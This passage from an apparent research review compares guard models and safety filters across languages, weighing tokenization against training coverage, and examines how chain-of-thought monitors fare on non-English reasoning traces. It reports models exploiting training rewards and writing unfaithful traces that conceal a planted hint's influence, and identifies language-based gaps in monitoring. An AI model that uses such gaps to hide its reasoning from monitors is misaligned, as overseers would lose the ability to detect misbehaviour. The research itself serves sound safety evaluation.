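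The English reversal shows that more tokens don't always mean less safety. Token count may have an effect, but in these models other influences outweighed it. The differences between model families suggest that one of these influences is how each company trained its models to refuse.

### Training coverage

The rival explanation is that the filter has too little training data. A filter first needs enough ordinary text to learn the language, then enough labelled examples to learn which messages are harmful, and it can lack either. Researchers have studied both kinds of training mostly in English. Lucas and colleagues reviewed 207 studies of AI safety and found that 189 covered only or mainly English, while 18 properly evaluated languages with little training text. They searched only for publications in English, so they may have missed some work on other languages.

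They also cite evidence that safety training works poorly in low-resource languages. Developers often use a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training so that the chatbot learns to prefer better ones. When reward models had to pick the better of two answers in these languages, they were right only 49–50% of the time, which is no better than chance. Training on such scores would be enough to explain a chatbot's bad behavior, without any effect from the tokenizer.

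Lucas and colleagues report that systems for detecting harmful content became substantially less accurate across 50 English dialects. This suggests that the cause is poor coverage of the dialects in training data rather than higher token counts. The evidence is not decisive, though, because unusual spellings can also raise the token count, as Petrov and colleagues found in Swiss German.

Labelled data can also make a filter less accurate if most of the examples in some language are attacks. The filter may then learn to treat the language itself as a warning sign and flag harmless messages in it. *HaloGuard 1.0* tries to prevent this by including both safe and unsafe examples in each of its 46 languages. A filter without this balance could raise more false alarms in Hindi than in English even if both needed the same number of tokens.

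Companies that sell moderation describe their language support in terms of training and testing:

| Service | Trained or tuned, and tested | Tested only |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock content filter, Classic tier | 3 languages | – |
| Amazon Bedrock content filter, Standard tier | 17 | 67 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 8 | – |
| Google Model Armor, June 2025 | not stated | 9 |

The counts for Bedrock's Standard tier include some languages twice, such as Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters. Microsoft says it trained and tested its models in English, German, Spanish, Japanese, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It says that quality may vary in other languages, and that customer-created categories currently work well only in English. Google Cloud listed the same eight languages and Korean for its prompt-injection and harmful-content filters, with a similar caution about other languages.

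The lists contain no accuracy figures, so "supported" may still cover a wide range of quality. Language support also doesn't closely track token counts. Bedrock's content filter supports Khmer but not Hausa, even though Khmer has a high token ratio under every tokenizer that Serval tested. AWS says it tuned the filter for 17 languages, including Hindi, but Hindi in Latin letters appears only on the list for forbidden topics. A Hindi user who switches to Latin letters may therefore reduce the token count but lose the tested support.

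### Results of multilingual guards

Test results for guard models are the most relevant evidence. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, describe a guard built on XLM-R, whose tokenizer treats many languages fairly evenly. They trained it to recognise unsafe text in 13 languages and then tested it on 11 others. The table gives the results for the larger of two versions, in order of its average on six safety benchmarks:

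| Language | Script | Average of six benchmarks | Aegis 2.0 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (in training) | Latin | 86.3 | 85.2 |
| Javanese | Latin | 86.3 | 82.2 |
| Slovenian | Latin | 86.3 | 84.4 |
| Galician | Latin | 86.1 | 83.7 |
| Marathi | Devanagari | 85.6 | 82.6 |
| Georgian | Georgian | 85.0 | 82.6 |
| Thai | Thai | 84.7 | 79.8 |
| Sinhala | Sinhala | 84.0 | 82.4 |
| Afrikaans | Latin | 84.0 | 80.2 |
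| Hausa | Latin | 83.9 | 78.3 |
| Pashto | Arabic | 83.6 | 80.5 |
| Icelandic | Latin | 82.6 | 78.0 |

The scores are F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe texts that the guard flags). A perfect guard would score 100. The averages hide some of the differences because two of the benchmarks, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, contain only harmful requests. A guard can't raise a false alarm on those, so flagging more text always improves its score. Aegis 2.0 is a better test because it contains both safe and unsafe text.

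On HarmBench, the smaller version of CREST scored 91.5 in Javanese and 80.9 in English, but on Aegis 2.0 it scored 80.2 in Javanese and 84.2 in English. This would happen if the model flagged Javanese text more readily than English text, whether or not the text was harmful.

Bansal and Mishra attribute Icelandic's low score to its complex word forms, which they say cause heavy fragmentation, but they give no token counts. Slovenian also has complex word forms, yet it scored closest to English on Aegis 2.0. Three of the four lowest scores on that benchmark were for languages written in the Latin alphabet, while Georgian, which has its own script, scored higher than all three. XLM-R's tokenizer is public, so anyone could count the tokens in these tests and check whether they predict the scores. Even then, 12 languages would be too few to separate the effect of fragmentation from the effect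 of how much Icelandic or Hausa text XLM-R was trained on.

Translation errors may account for part of the gaps. Bansal and Mishra used machine translation for their non-English benchmarks, and even more careful translations can contain errors. Native speakers checked 945 translated requests for Zhang and colleagues and found problems in 11% of them. In Bengali, a request to hot-wire a car had become a question about warming one up. A guard that allows this question is correct, but the benchmark counts it as a miss.

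The same study includes results for three other guards in European languages. PolyGuard Smol and DuoGuard both come from small Qwen models, so they split text in the same way. The English column is an average of the same six benchmarks:

| Guard | English | French | Spanish | German | Portuguese | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard Smol | 87.3 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 84.7 | 85.3 | 86.0 |
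| DuoGuard | 73.2 | 73.8 | 74.1 | 76.9 | 67.4 | 61.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 85.8 | 84.1 | 83.5 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 84.0 |

French and Spanish need about 50% more tokens than English under Qwen's tokenizer, yet PolyGuard Smol scored only 0.7 points lower in each than in English. DuoGuard scored higher in French, Spanish and German than in English, but almost 12 points lower in Italian. Both guards received the same Italian text in the same tokens, so tokenization can't explain why PolyGuard Smol scored 24.6 points higher than DuoGuard in Italian. The two guards had different safety training, and PolyGuard's covered 17 languages.

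These languages all have low or moderate token ratios. A guard can handle about 50% more tokens with little loss, but a ratio of 5 or 10 might cause a larger one. CREST's results in Indian languages don't settle this either. Bansal and Mishra tested the larger CREST on prompts from *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark in 12 South Asian languages, and report a score of 81.8, compared with 84.9 on an English version. But XLM-R averages only 1.47 tokens per word on these prompts, so it hardly fragments them.

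### Experiments that change one cause at a time

CREST also includes an experiment that changes only the safety training and keeps the tokenization the same. Bansal and Mishra trained one guard on Hindi examples, one on Kannada and one on Sindhi, then tested each on the same 15 Indian languages. The Hindi guard averaged 85.6, the Kannada guard 84.8 and the Sindhi guard 78.0, so the choice of training language alone changed the average by up to 7.6 points.

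The guard trained on Sindhi scored 85.6 in Sindhi itself, which makes poor Sindhi translations a less likely explanation for the last result. It seems to have learned the task but not how to apply it to the other languages. The guard trained on Hindi scored slightly higher in Sindhi, at 86.1. A filter can apparently do well in a language without any labelled examples in it if it was trained on examples in a suitable related language.

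The opposite experiment keeps the training text the same and changes the tokenizer. Al Kautsar and Koto (2025), in *Parallel Tokenizers*, did this for 13 languages with little training text, including Amharic, Hausa, Igbo and Javanese. They trained two small models from scratch on the same Wikipedia articles. One had an ordinary shared tokenizer and averaged 1.89 tokens per word. The other had a separate tokenizer for each language, which reduced the average to 1.57. They then trained both models to classify text, including hate speech in African languages:

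| Share of labelled data | Hate-speech F1, 1.89 tokens per word | Hate-speech F1, 1.57 tokens per word |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.6 | 69.8 |
| 50% | 67.3 | 67.4 |
| 10% | 59.8 | 60.2 |
| 1% | 44.7 | 46.7 |

The model with fewer tokens scored higher every time, but none of these differences was statistically significant. With all the data, its lead was 0.2 points, while scores from repeated runs of the same model varied by about 1.2. Increasing the share of labelled data from 1% to 100% had a much larger effect, raising both models' scores by over 20 points.

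The new tokenizer significantly improved the detection of emotions in text. With all the labelled data, the score on a set of Ethiopian languages rose from 55.0 to 57.0. Tokens per word had fallen most in this group, for example from 2.61 to 1.83 in Tigrinya, so the lower token count seems to explain the gain. But with only 10% or 1% of the data, the model with the new tokenizer did slightly worse than the ordinary one.

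Even the significant gains may not come from shorter text. The new tokenizers also gave words with the same meaning one shared entry across languages, so *eat* in English and *ci* in Hausa start from the same vector. That could help a model transfer what it learns from one language to another, regardless of the number of tokens. The two models were also trained with different learning rates. Al Kautsar and Koto cut all texts at 128 tokens, so the ordinary tokenizer may have lost a little more of the longest texts.

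This is still the closest test of whether higher token counts reduce accuracy on a filter-like task. It suggests that cutting tokens per word by about a sixth makes little difference to hate speech detection. It can't show what happens when one tokenizer needs five times as many tokens as another, and it could have missed a real effect of a point or less.

Research on text prediction suggests that the effect of fragmentation may depend on whether the model saw the language in training. *TokEval* (2026) compares tokenizers by the number of bits a model needs to predict each byte of text, where fewer is better. Across 215 languages, 184 of which were absent from the training data of both the tokenizer and the model, higher fertility went with better predictions (the correlation between fertility and bits per byte was −0.57). In the smaller group of languages, most of which the models had seen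 in training, higher fertility went with worse predictions.

A possible reason is that a model has been trained on every byte many times, including the bytes used to write languages that were not in its training data. A longer token from such a language may occur so rarely that the model learns almost nothing about it. Adding vocabulary entries for a language without adding training text might then shorten the text without making the model better at reading it. Predicting text is a different task from detecting harm, but the reversal is a reason to doubt that fewer tokens always help.

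*TokEval* also found that Tamil and Bengali were much harder to predict than German and Spanish under every tokenizer. Anyone who plotted fertility against prediction quality across these languages could therefore mistake a fixed difference between the languages for an effect of the tokenizer.

Researchers can separate the effects of fragmentation and scarce data because the two don't always occur together. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) describes a design flaw in the step that cuts text into chunks before the tokenizer merges any symbols. The flaw breaks words apart at vowel signs in scripts such as Devanagari, and at diacritics in Arabic and Hebrew. It doesn't affect Latin, Cyrillic, Korean or Chinese text. Developers may think they need more data in the affected languages, but no amount of it would help. To isolate the effect of fragmentation, researchers could train two copies of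 a guard on the same text, one with the flaw and one without, and compare their errors.

*IndicSafe* tested a narrower explanation, that models behaved inconsistently across its 12 languages because their tokenizers lacked some scripts. Mistral 7B, for instance, refused 61.6% of prompts in Punjabi and 24.0% in Odia. The researchers ran 5,000 prompts through the tokenizers of XLM-R and IndicBERT, found no unknown markers and concluded that missing scripts did not cause the inconsistency. But Mistral and the other models whose refusal rates the paper lists use different tokenizers from the two it checked. A tokenizer can also avoid unknown markers through byte fallback, which still fragments the text heavily.

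Romanized text would be another good way to test whether fragmentation or training coverage matters more. Qwen2.5's tokenizer needs far fewer tokens for romanized Hindi than for Devanagari, so if fragmentation is the main problem, a guard that uses it should do better on the romanized version. If training coverage matters more and the guard's labelled examples are mostly in Devanagari, it should do worse. Sarvam-30B's tokenizer needs more tokens for romanized Hindi, so testing a guard that uses it as well would show whether any difference in accuracy comes from the token count or the script.

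### False alarms in longer token sequences

A high token ratio could also cause errors without making a text harder to understand. If a guard scores every token and stops the reply as soon as one score passes a threshold, more tokens mean more chances of a false alarm, just as more overlapping windows do. This is an inference from the design, not a measured result.

Suppose that each token in a harmless reply has a probability *p* of causing a false alarm, and that tokens are independent. For a reply of *n* tokens, the chance of at least one false alarm is

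1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.01%, a 400-token reply in English has a 3.9% chance of a false alarm. The chance rises to 11.3% at *r* = 3, where the same reply takes 1,200 tokens, and to 18.1% at *r* = 5, where it takes 2,000.

A guard usually gives neighbouring tokens similar scores because they belong to the same sentence, so real scores are not independent. If the score changed only when the meaning did, splitting a word into five tokens instead of one would repeat the same score five times and add no false alarms. The true increase is probably between zero and the figures above. Byte fallback might raise it, because the guard would have to score a word after seeing only part of one of its characters, and such scores could be erratic.

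In a language with a high token ratio, a guard that scores each token has more chances to raise an alarm, so both correct and false alarms could increase. F1 might then barely change even if users of that language saw many more harmless replies cut off. An operator who chose the threshold using English replies would not see the problem. Google Cloud advises Model Armor's customers to test their settings on known safe and harmful examples. For a guard that scores each token, those examples should include harmless replies of normal length in every language its users write.

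To find out whether token count causes extra false alarms, the operator could run the same harmless replies through the guard twice. The first run would use every token's score, and the second would use only the score at the end of each sentence, so that a translation has about as many chances to trigger an alarm as the English original. If the difference in false alarm rates between languages disappeared in the second run, the number of scores would be the likely cause. If it remained, the guard would probably be less accurate in some languages regardless of token count.

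## Monitoring a model's reasoning in other languages

A reasoning monitor reads a model's written reasoning, or trace. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that this could catch misbehaviour that a monitor of the model's actions alone would miss. Models that exploit a flaw in their training reward or manipulate data often write in the trace that they are doing so. The number of tokens the monitor has to process depends largely on the language of the trace.

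### The language of the trace

Many models reason in English whatever language the user writes in. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave models exam questions in 15 languages and told them to think in the language of the question. Qwen3 32B wrote 81% of its reasoning sentences in Chinese for Chinese questions and 70% in Arabic for Arabic questions. For each of the other 12 non-English languages, it wrote 5% or less in the language of the question.

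An operator can push a model to reason in the user's language by writing the first sentence of its reasoning in that language. This raised the share of Qwen3 32B's reasoning sentences written in Bengali from 0% to 85%, and in Yoruba from 5% to 91%. The effect on accuracy varied. In Bengali, accuracy fell from 56% to 34% for a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning, but rose from 51% to 65% for Qwen3 32B.

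Reasoning "in English" can still include a good deal of the user's language. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) gave 1,000 Greek questions to a model not specially trained to reason in Greek. None of its traces was at least 90% Greek, but only 4.2% were purely English. In the median trace, a third of the letters were Greek. The surrounding framework was in English and began with sentences such as "We need to answer a multiple-choice question in Greek".

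Developers have a reason to leave this habit alone, because models often reason better in English. Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025), in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 20,000 English traces and gave it 500 maths problems in ten languages. It solved 94.6% of the English ones. For the other languages, they compared reasoning in English with reasoning in the language of the problem:

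| Language of the problem | Solved, reasoning in English | Solved, reasoning in that language |
|---|---|---|
| French | 94.4% | 89.2% |
| Japanese | 93.2% | 77.6% |
| Thai | 91.6% | 77.4% |
| Chinese | 96.0% | 70.6% |
| Marathi | 89.8% | 45.6% |
| Telugu | 90.2% | 30.0% |
| Swahili | 71.4% | 21.2% |

In the Telugu row, the model solved 90% of the problems when it could reason in English, so it understood most of them but had trouble sustaining a long argument in Telugu. Larger models didn't close the gap on harder competition problems, where a 32-billion-parameter model reasoning in any of the other languages did no better than a 7-billion-parameter model working entirely in English.

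The gap may come from training rather than the languages themselves. When Barua and colleagues trained the same Qwen3 model on just 1,000 traces translated into Telugu, its score on competition problems in Telugu rose from 3.3% to 15.3%. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained several models on about 59,000 Greek reasoning examples, after which the models reasoned in Greek on 97–98% of Greek questions. In a controlled comparison that changed only the language of the trace, accuracy differed by 1.4 points, while repeating the same training with a different random seed changed accuracy by up to 7.7 points.

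An operator therefore can't assume that traces will stay in English. A company that adapts an open model for Greek users may want it to reason in Greek so that the users can check its work, which would also affect any monitor that reads the traces.

### The cost of reading a trace

If the reasoning trace stays in English, only the user's message and the model's reply take more tokens. Suppose a Hindi speaker uses DeepSeek R1, and the monitor shares R1's tokenizer, which needs 2.90 times as many tokens for Hindi news text as for English. Suppose also that the message would take 100 tokens in English and the reply 400, and that the policy prompt takes 300. The trace takes 3,816 tokens, which is R1's average in English on four sets of maths problems in Ahuja, Vaddamanu and Patra (2025), *EfficientXLang*.

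| Text the monitor reads | English user | Hindi user, English trace | Hindi user, same trace in Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy prompt | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Message | 100 | 290 | 290 |
| Trace | 3,816 | 3,816 | 11,066 |
| Reply | 400 | 1,160 | 1,160 |
| Total | 4,616 | 5,566 | 12,816 |
| Relative to English | 1.00 | 1.21 | 2.78 |

Like a long policy prompt, the English trace keeps the relative cost down to 1.21, but the Hindi user's message and reply still add 950 tokens. Without the trace, the monitor would process 2.19 times as many tokens for the Hindi user as for the English user.

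A mixed trace falls between the last two columns. Greek takes about 2.4 times as many tokens per word as English in the models that Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained. A trace with a third of its words in Greek and the rest in English would take roughly 1.5 times as many tokens as an English trace with the same number of words.

The last column applies only if the model's reasoning is the same in Hindi as in English but takes more tokens. When Ahuja and colleagues told R1 to reason in Hindi, however, its traces averaged 3,521 tokens, fewer than in English. With a trace of that length, the monitor would read 5,271 tokens, or 1.14 times the English total.

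### Tokens per idea and the number of ideas

The length of a trace depends on how many tokens the tokenizer needs for each idea and on how many ideas the model writes down:

trace length relative to English = *r* × (content written in L ÷ content written in English)

The token ratio *r* assumes equal content, but a model that reasons afresh in each language can write more or less. Ahuja and colleagues measured the combined result for R1 by giving it English maths problems and telling it to reason in one of seven other languages. It followed the instruction in 90–100% of traces. The table below divides R1's relative trace length by the token ratios that Serval measured on news text with DeepSeek's tokenizer:

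| Language | Mean trace, tokens | Relative to English | *r* on news text | Implied content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3,816 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Chinese | 3,009 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Spanish | 2,677 | 0.70 | 1.43 | 0.49 |
| Arabic | 2,738 | 0.72 | 1.70 | 0.42 |
| Hindi | 3,521 | 0.92 | 2.90 | 0.32 |

The last column is probably too low for Spanish, Arabic and Hindi. Maths traces are full of digits and formulas, which take the same number of tokens in every language, so their real token ratio *r* is closer to 1 than the ratio for news. If *r* were 1, the implied content would equal the relative length. R1's Hindi traces therefore held less content than its English ones, somewhere between a third and nine tenths as much.

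Ahuja and colleagues reproduce one problem in full, simplifying √242, which shows what a model may leave out when it reasons in another language. In English, Qwen3 factored the number, found the answer, squared it to check it, then factored the number again in a different order and confirmed the result once more. In Chinese, it factored the number once and gave the answer.

Ahuja and colleagues had GPT-4o translate the traces into English to test whether the savings came only from compact languages. They report that the translations were still shorter than R1's own English traces, but the token counts they cite are for the untranslated traces. A translator may also shorten a trace. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that asking for a translation of a chain of thought produced "a tidy summary", so they generated new Greek traces instead. The √242 example supports the claim that models sometimes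 write fewer steps in another language, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

Reasoning in another language did not always save tokens. On one set of competition problems, R1 used 14% more tokens in Hindi than in English and 11% more in Turkish. Accuracy did not drop on the easier problems, but it did on the hardest set. On that set, the chance that at least one of four traces was both correct and in the requested language was 25% lower for Korean than for English, and 19% lower for Hindi and Turkish.

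The results for the other two models are harder to use. QwQ, a reasoning model based on Qwen2.5, averaged 746 tokens when told to reason in Spanish and 6,249 in English. But it followed the instruction in only 6% of cases, so the drop can't be attributed to reasoning in Spanish.

In *Mythbuster*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) found no general token saving from writing to AI models in Chinese instead of English, despite a popular claim that programmers can save up to 40% this way. They tested three models on 50 software repair tasks and report that Chinese prompts took 1.28 times as many tokens per task as English ones with MiniMax-2.7, 1.09 times with GPT-5.4-mini and 0.98 times with GLM-5.

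These three ratios may come from a calculation error. Ren and colleagues counted 50 English tasks and 39 Chinese ones for MiniMax-2.7, and 50 ÷ 39 is also 1.28. For each model, multiplying the average by the number of tasks gives almost exactly the same total in both languages, as if someone had divided one total by two different task counts. Their separate comparison of tokenizers doesn't have this problem. On 23 task descriptions, the Chinese version took between 0.92 and 1.15 times as many tokens as the English one, depending on the tokenizer, which is far from a 40% reduction. All three models also solved a smaller share of the tasks in Chinese. But the models may not have reasoned in the language of the prompt, so this study is weak evidence about the length of Chinese traces.

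Kirouane and Petrocheilos count words and tokens separately, which makes the two influences easier to see. This table gives the median length of a trace for a Greek question before and after they trained each model to reason in Greek:

| Model | Tokens before | Tokens after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 1,788 | 586 | 67% fewer |
| Nemotron | 681 | 638 | 6% fewer |
| gpt-oss-20b | 396 | 640 | 62% more |

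Greek takes more tokens per word, but Qwen's Greek traces used so many fewer words that their total token count fell. The original gpt-oss traces were already terse, so there was little to cut, and the switch to Greek made them more expensive. The training examples also taught the models a style of reasoning, so the shorter Qwen traces may have little to do with Greek itself. The cost of monitoring Greek traces could fall or rise by more than half, depending on the model.

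Barua and colleagues found that models were less accurate in languages where their reasoning traces were longer. On competition problems, the correlation between a language's accuracy and its average number of tokens per response was −0.82 for the model trained on English traces and −0.92 for models trained on translated ones. With length measured in bytes, the correlations weakened to −0.16 and −0.36. This suggests that the relationship depends partly on how the tokenizer treats each language. Byte counts don't measure the amount of content either, because they vary by script.

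A fixed limit on reasoning tokens can also reduce the number of ideas a trace contains. Kirouane and Petrocheilos point out that the same limit is about 2.4 times tighter in Greek than in English. A model that reaches the limit may have to answer before it has finished reasoning, leaving the monitor with an incomplete trace. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that penalizing long traces during training could lead a model to skip important steps. If the penalty counted tokens, it would be larger for languages that need more tokens to express the same content, although no one seems to have tested this.

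Some long traces contain hardly any reasoning. Barua and colleagues classified the errors of a 70-billion-parameter model and found that failures to produce proper output, such as endless repetition, made up 0.7% of its errors when it reasoned in English and 11.3% when it reasoned in the language of the problem. Running a monitor on a looping trace to the end means paying to process thousands of tokens that contain almost no useful information.

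### How much the answer depends on the trace

A trace is useful to a monitor only if it is related to what the model does. Researchers test this part of faithfulness by changing the trace and checking whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same whatever the trace contains, the model probably reached it some other way.

Zhao and colleagues ran such a test on 250 school maths problems in 11 languages, with traces in the language of the problem. They changed a number in the last sentence of each trace and counted how often the model's answer matched the false number:

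| Model | English | Spanish | Chinese | Thai | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 56% | 62% | 71% | 59% | 53% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 26% | 58% | 54% | 62% | 59% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 12% | 51% | 59% | 61% | 60% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 52% | 50% | 63% | 44% | 33% |
| R1-Llama-70B | 24% | 41% | 7% | 56% | 53% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2% | 6% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

The R1 models in the table are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models depend more on their reasoning traces in languages other than English. That is clearly true of the two larger R1-Qwen models, but R1-Llama-8B copied the false number more often in English than in Thai or Swahili, and R1-Llama-70B copied it least in Chinese. Qwen3 32B almost always ignored the error, perhaps because it had seen the problems in training.

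The token ratio doesn't explain the pattern. With the R1-Qwen tokenizer, Telugu needs about seven times as many tokens as English, while Spanish needs about 1.45 times as many. Yet R1-Qwen-32B copied the false number less often in Telugu (40% of cases) than in Spanish.

Cutting text out of the trace gave weaker results. When Zhao and colleagues removed the last third, R1-Qwen-32B's accuracy fell by 27% of its original value in English, 40% in Spanish and 43% in Swahili, but by only 25% in Thai and 16% in Chinese. Accuracy rose in Telugu, possibly because the traces were so poor that the model did better with less of them. In a related test, a 14-billion-parameter model solved 87% of Telugu problems when given its own Chinese traces for the same problems, while its accuracy in Chinese dropped to 40% when given its Telugu traces.

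A model may also settle on an answer before the trace reaches it. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked the model to answer the same 250 problems after seeing none of its trace, then the first 10% of the trace's sentences, then 20%, and so on. In English, French and Chinese, R1-Qwen-32B solved about a fifth of the problems without seeing any of the trace.

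Liu and colleagues' first score averages the model's accuracy over all these stages. The second counts only correct answers that had not yet appeared in the visible part of the trace. R1-Qwen-32B scored 0.75 and 0.53 in English, compared with 0.38 and 0.30 in Swahili. Liu and colleagues interpret the lower second score as weaker hidden reasoning in Swahili, but the model was also much less accurate there. Dividing the second score by the first shows that 71% of the model's correct answers in English, and 79% in Swahili, came before the answer appeared in the visible trace.

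Difficulty mattered more than language. On competition problems, the same ratio was only 33% in English, and the model rarely found the right answer early in any language. This is encouraging for monitoring, because a model that can't solve a hard problem without its trace can't easily leave the important steps out of it.

### A one-word error in eight languages

Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Reliance Hypothesis* whether a model depends more on its reasoning trace when it knows less. They tested four models, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,347 multiple-choice questions in eight languages, including English and Yoruba. About half the questions tested knowledge of subjects such as medicine and world religions, and the rest tested reasoning in mathematics and formal logic.

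After a model had written its trace and answer, the researchers altered the trace in one of four ways. They replaced one word with its opposite, kept only the first third of the trace, replaced every character with a dot, or paraphrased most of the text and let the model finish it. They then measured how much less probable the model's original answer became:

drop = log P(answer, original trace) − log P(answer, altered trace)

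A drop above 0.01 counted as a shift, meaning the answer's probability fell by at least about 1% of its value, for example from 90% to 89%. On knowledge questions, the one-word error shifted 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. Most of these answers stayed the same but became less probable. In world religions, the subject with the steepest trend, the error changed about 2% of answers in English and 10% in Yoruba.

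Resck and colleagues attribute this to what the model can recall. When a question about religion is in English, the model may recall the answer and give it despite a mistake in its reasoning trace. In Yoruba it can recall less, so its answer more often follows the trace, including the mistake. On maths and logic questions, where the model has to work out the answer in any language, the one-word error had about the same average effect across languages.

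Comparing answers to the same question in both languages also shows that the error changed Yoruba answers more often than English ones. Among knowledge questions that a model answered properly in both languages, the error changed only the Yoruba answer 80 times and only the English answer 9 times. For reasoning questions, the counts were 73 and 40.

If this explanation is right, the trace determines the answer more often in languages where the model has less knowledge. However, an operator can't use the model's confidence to identify which answers depend on the trace. Answers depended more on the trace in languages where the model's average confidence was lower, but within any one language, less confident answers didn't depend on it more than the others.

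Trace length is another possible explanation, because the same content takes more tokens in languages with little training text. Resck and colleagues checked this by sorting traces into ten bands by token count and comparing traces within each band. The one-word results hardly changed. The test that kept only the first third of the trace had shown a different pattern, with larger effects on reasoning questions in languages with more training text, and that pattern also stayed the same. Trace length therefore doesn't seem to have caused either result.

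The adjustment doesn't rule out every effect of tokenization, because a short Yoruba trace with heavily split words can fall into the same band as a long English trace with whole words. Resck and colleagues also acknowledge that eight languages are too few to separate the effect of tokenization from that of script or the amount of training text. But if tokenization affected knowledge and reasoning questions equally, it could not explain why the pattern appears mainly on knowledge questions.

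The Yoruba results also come from a small and possibly unusual set of answers. The models produced a usable trace and answer for 97% of English questions but only 35% of Yoruba ones. The Yoruba rate was 4% for Aya Expanse and 13% for Llama 3.1. Of the usable Yoruba answers, 31% were correct, compared with 25% for guessing.

The model that inserted the errors followed the instruction to change a single word in only 67% of English traces and about half of those in Bengali and Swahili. When the researchers included only the single-word changes, models still depended more on the trace for knowledge questions in languages with less training text, but the difference between knowledge and reasoning questions was no longer statistically significant. Qwen2.5 showed almost no trend on knowledge questions when the researchers averaged over all four alterations. Larger models may know more in Yoruba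 and behave more like these models did in English.

### What the trace leaves out

Even if the answer depends on the trace, the trace may not show what influenced the answer. To test this, researchers plant a hint in the question that points to a wrong answer. If the model then chooses that answer, a faithful trace would show that the hint was the reason.

*The Fragility of Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Across Typologically Diverse Languages* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports hint tests on 16 models in 13 languages. One kind of hint named the wrong answer, and the other gave a formula for finding the correct letter, (K + Q) mod 4, without defining K or Q. When a model chose the hinted answer, the researchers judged whether its reasoning trace faithfully showed the hint's influence. On average, they classed 95.9% of these traces as unfaithful.

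A trace can count as unfaithful even if it mentions the hint, so the 95.9% figure is not the share of traces that hid it. In one example, Qwen3 32B worked through a chemistry question and correctly arrived at A. It then set both K and Q in the formula to 1 without a good reason and calculated that the answer was C, as the hint had suggested. The model openly discussed the hint in its trace, but Onyame and colleagues count the trace as unfaithful because the model chose the values to justify the hinted answer. They attribute most failures to invented procedures like this.

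A monitor might well notice such a trace, since it contains both the correct answer and the strange calculation. In another example, gpt-oss-120b called the hint nonsense in its trace, settled on A, and then gave C in its reply. A monitor would have to read the reply as well as the trace to spot the contradiction. How far these tests measure misbehaviour is also debatable, because the hint is part of the prompt and a model that applies it may be trying to follow instructions.

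Onyame and colleagues report the strongest failures in languages with little training text. But failures were already close to the maximum for most combinations of model and language, so languages had little room to differ. The result is better evidence that reasoning traces can mislead in any language than that they mislead more outside English.

This is compatible with Resck and colleagues' finding that answers depended more on the trace in Yoruba than in English, because the hint tests measure a different property, whether the trace reveals the hint. Suppose a hint leads a model to write a false calculation that ends in C, and the model then follows the calculation. Changing a number in the calculation would change the answer, so the answer depends on the trace, but the trace would still fail the hint test if it never mentioned the hint. Resck and colleagues make the same distinction and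 recommend testing both properties in every language.

When a model depends on its trace, the steps leading to a harmful action are more likely to appear in the text. But the text may still not show why the model took those steps. Monitoring for harmful plans could therefore work well on traces that fail every hint test, but monitoring for hidden motives could not.

### Monitors that read non-English traces

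None of these studies measures how often a monitor catches misbehaviour. No published test appears to compare a monitor's detection rate on traces in different languages, so the findings on faithfulness are at best indirect evidence of how detection varies by language.

Reasoning traces are hard for safety filters to judge, apart from any difficulty with language. *HarmThoughts* (2026) cites tests in which Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's moderation service lost up to 20 points of F1 on reasoning traces. A trace often mixes safe and unsafe sentences, and a model may mention a dangerous topic before deciding not to help with it. A filter that already struggles with Hindi messages would face both problems in a Hindi trace.

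*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a score for legibility, or how easily a monitor can follow a reasoning trace. A trace scores 0 if it is not in the language of the prompt, on the grounds that a monitor should flag an unexpected change of language. An English trace for a Hindi question therefore scores 0, although many models reason in English by default and an English-trained monitor may find English easier to read than Hindi. The paper acknowledges that the rule may not suit models that reason mainly in one language, and suggests that a later version could accept any language with plenty of training text.

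*HarmThoughts* could be used for a direct test. It contains 1,018 traces from four model families, with each sentence labelled by its role in causing or preventing harm. Researchers could translate the traces into several languages and test a monitor on the same content in each. They would also need harmless traces to compare detection rates at the same false-alarm rate. Some traces should come from models that originally reasoned in the language being tested, because translation may remove hesitations and changes of plan that are needed for monitoring.

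The same test could separate the effect of token limits from the effect of how well the monitor understands each language. The monitor would read each trace once in full and once cut off after, say, 2,000 tokens. If it did equally well in every language on the full traces but worse in Hindi on the shortened ones, the token limit would explain the gap. If it also did worse on the full Hindi traces, a larger token budget alone would not close the gap.

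## Ways to make monitoring cost and coverage more even

An operator that can't change a monitor's tokenizer can translate each text into English before monitoring it. The monitor then processes about as many tokens for a Telugu message as for its English equivalent. But the translation model has to process the original and generate the English version, and providers charge more for output tokens than for input tokens.

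### The price of translating first

Suppose a message would take *n* tokens in English and *k* monitors have to read it. The translator and the monitors share one tokenizer and one input price, and output costs four times as much as input. Measured in input tokens, the cost is:

reading the original = *k·r·n*

translating, then reading = *r·n* + 4*n* + *k·n*

Translating is therefore cheaper only when

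*k* > (*r* + 4) ÷ (*r* − 1)

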